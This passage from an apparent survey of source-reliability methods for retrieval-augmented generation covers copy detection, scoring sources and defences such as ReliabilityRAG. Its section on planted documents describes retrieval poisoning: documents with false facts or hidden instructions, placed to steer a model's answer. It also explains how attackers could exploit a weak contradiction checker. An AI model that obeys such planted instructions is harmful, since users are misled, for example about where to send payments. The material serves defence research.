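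The researchers used their own labels to simulate the feedback. For two of the three datasets, they also invented the sources, and never put factual and false documents in the same source. Without the links based on these sources, the 49% figure fell to 44%. Real sources contain both true and false claims, so they would probably help less than the invented ones.

### Copied sources

The example of the five computer scientists has two more sources, both copied from source 3. Source 4 is an exact copy, and source 5 has one change. Because of these copies, a majority vote among the five sources gives the wrong employer for DeWitt, Carey and Halevy. Rescoring then makes matters worse, because it gives higher scores to sources that agree with the majority. Source 3 gets 5 out of 5, while source 1, which is right about everyone, gets 2.

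Dong and colleagues detect copying between sources by looking for shared errors. Suppose two sources are each right 80% of the time and each question has five possible wrong answers. If the sources are independent, they give the same wrong answer on 0.2 × 0.2 / 5 = 0.8% of questions. If one copies 80% of its answers from the other, they do so on about 16%. A shared error therefore multiplies the odds of copying by about 20. A shared correct answer multiplies the odds by only 1.2, because accurate sources often agree anyway. A disagreement divides them by 5.

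On these assumptions, the three errors and two correct answers that sources 3 and 4 share multiply the odds of copying by about 12,000. Sources 1 and 2 share three correct answers and disagree twice, which divides the odds by about 14. But this calculation uses the true employers. If a program took the majority's answers as true, sources 1 and 2 would appear to share two errors. Their odds of copying would rise by a factor of about 20, compared with 2.5 for sources 3 and 4, so the program would identify the wrong pair as the more likely copiers. It therefore has to estimate copying and truth together, and can still go wrong if it starts from majority answers that are false.

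The method also compares sources in pairs, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of sources. In 2015, the Google team described detecting copies among billions of web sources as an open problem.

### Varying reliability and short records

A single score per source doesn't show how the source's reliability varies by subject. The score also depends on which claims the record includes. PolitiFact, which supplied the politicians' claims, checks statements that seem to need checking, so a politician who scores 16.5% there may still be right about most ordinary matters.

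One remedy is to keep a separate score for each subject, but each score is then estimated from fewer claims. If a source has been right on 9 out of 10 questions, its true reliability could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. On a two-answer question, its weight could therefore be anywhere from 0.2 to about 6. In the Google data, 74% of web addresses supplied fewer than five statements. Dong and colleagues tried treating each kind of fact on each page as a separate source and merging those with too few statements. Merging makes the estimates steadier but less specific.

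A new source has no record, so it needs a default score. Knowledge-Based Trust started every source at 0.8, while Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon gave unknown types 0.35, less than they gave blogs. A low default shuts out honest newcomers, but a high one lets a dishonest publisher recover its standing by changing its name. An old record can mislead too. Hwang and colleagues note that a reliable account may suddenly spread falsehoods if someone hacks it, and their system would not detect the change until its next update.

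A language model can also judge credibility from the text. *ReliableRAG* (2026) uses GLM-4-Flash to grade documents and single claims extracted from them. Its grades scored 0.86 at separating credible from non-credible documents, but only 0.67 for single claims, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Hwang and colleagues object to grading that relies on a model's own knowledge, because retrieval is meant to supply what the model doesn't know. A true report of a surprising event could get a low grade because the model doesn't know about the event.

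### Planted documents

Most of the errors in this section so far have been accidental or random, but people can also plant documents where a retrieval system will find them, in order to change the model's answer. The more readily a model accepts supplied documents, the more easily a planted one can mislead it. When Hwang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B documents from a single source, it answered correctly 96% of the time if the documents were true, and repeated the false answer 76% of the time if they were false. Training or instructing a model to follow documents more closely will usually raise both figures.

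A collection's average accuracy is a poor guide to the risk from planted documents, because whoever plants one also chooses the question it affects. Even if 99% of a company's documents are right, the other 1% could include the only one that answers a question about where to send a payment.

A system can guard against forged labels by recording the address it fetched each document from and using that address to look up the source's score. This prevents another page from passing as a government site, but it doesn't help if the false text appears on the government site itself, for instance in a public comment.

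Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) propose a defence in *ReliabilityRAG* that doesn't need a record for each source. The model answers the question from each document separately, and a second program checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system then looks for the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, and gives the model only that set. If several sets are equally large, it picks the one whose documents the search engine ranked higher.

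The table shows GPT-4o mini's accuracy on questions about recent news when one of the ten documents was malicious.

| Method | No malicious document | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77% | 49% | 64% |
| RobustRAG, an older method that votes on keywords | 71% | 68% | 70% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |

The defence recovered most of the lost accuracy, and lowered the score by only one point when there was no attack. RobustRAG lowered scores more, especially for longer answers. In biography writing without an attack, it scored 61 out of 100, compared with 81 for no defence and 80 for ReliabilityRAG. The malicious documents in these tests contained hidden instructions rather than false facts, although the researchers report similar trends for false facts.

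Shen and colleagues also prove that the chance of selecting a malicious document becomes very small as the number of documents grows. The proof assumes that at most a fifth of the documents are malicious and that the program rarely misjudges contradictions. The program they used was about 91% accurate on an ordinary test but 70% on one with deliberately difficult examples. Someone planting malicious documents has an incentive to make them similarly difficult.

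This method can also discard the only correct report. Suppose a president has just lost office, and one of ten retrieved documents reports it while the other nine still describe him as president. The nine agree with each other, so the system removes the tenth, even if the search engine ranked it first. Fixed scores can do the same if the news appears first on a low-rated site. A deployer could reduce the risk by comparing dates before looking for contradictions, or by showing the model the dissenting document with a warning instead of deleting it. Either change would also give a planted document another chance to reach the model.

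The preference for higher-ranked documents also assumes that high positions are difficult to manipulate. Shen and colleagues argue that they are, because search companies have spent decades fighting manipulation. This is a good reason to expect fewer planted documents near the top, but a weaker reason to expect the top results to be more accurate, since the Google team found almost no relation between PageRank and reliability.

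### What remains for the model

Even if every source is scored perfectly, the model still has to read the documents, and its trained memory can affect how it reads them. When the documents in Hwang and colleagues' test were irrelevant, Llama 3 8B should have replied "I don't know", but did so only 51% of the time. It gave the correct answer in 26% of cases, presumably from memory, and invented an answer in 23%. RA-RAG would credit or blame the source for these answers, although the source's documents did not address the question. The program that discards unsupported answers reduced the correct answers to 4% of cases and the invented ones to 5%. It also raised RA-RAG's final accuracy from 49.0% to 53.7% in a test where most of the unreliable sources' documents were irrelevant.

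Discarding these answers also excludes the model's trained memory from the vote, which sometimes loses good evidence. On the trivia questions in the same study, Llama 3 8B was right 62.1% of the time without documents, but only 54.4% with ordinary retrieval from nine sources, seven of them unreliable. RA-RAG reached 72.2%. The odds formula would count memory as one more source with its own reliability, but the researchers did not test whether adding memory to the vote would improve RA-RAG's score.

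If the system gives the model several documents instead of a finished answer, the model must also weigh them. Li and Chen tested how well a model uses trust scores included in the prompt, along with an instruction to rely more on higher-scoring documents. The table gives Gemini 2.5 Flash's results on one dataset.

| What the system does with the trust scores | Factual documents in the top five | Correct answers |
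|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 28% |
| Shows the model scores it has not optimised | 54% | 27% |
| Shows the model optimised scores | 54% | 35% |
| Uses optimised scores to choose the documents | 87% | 41% |
| Does both | 88% | 46% |

The model made some use of good scores, but choosing the documents for it helped more. With both methods, 88% of the documents it received were factual, yet it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.
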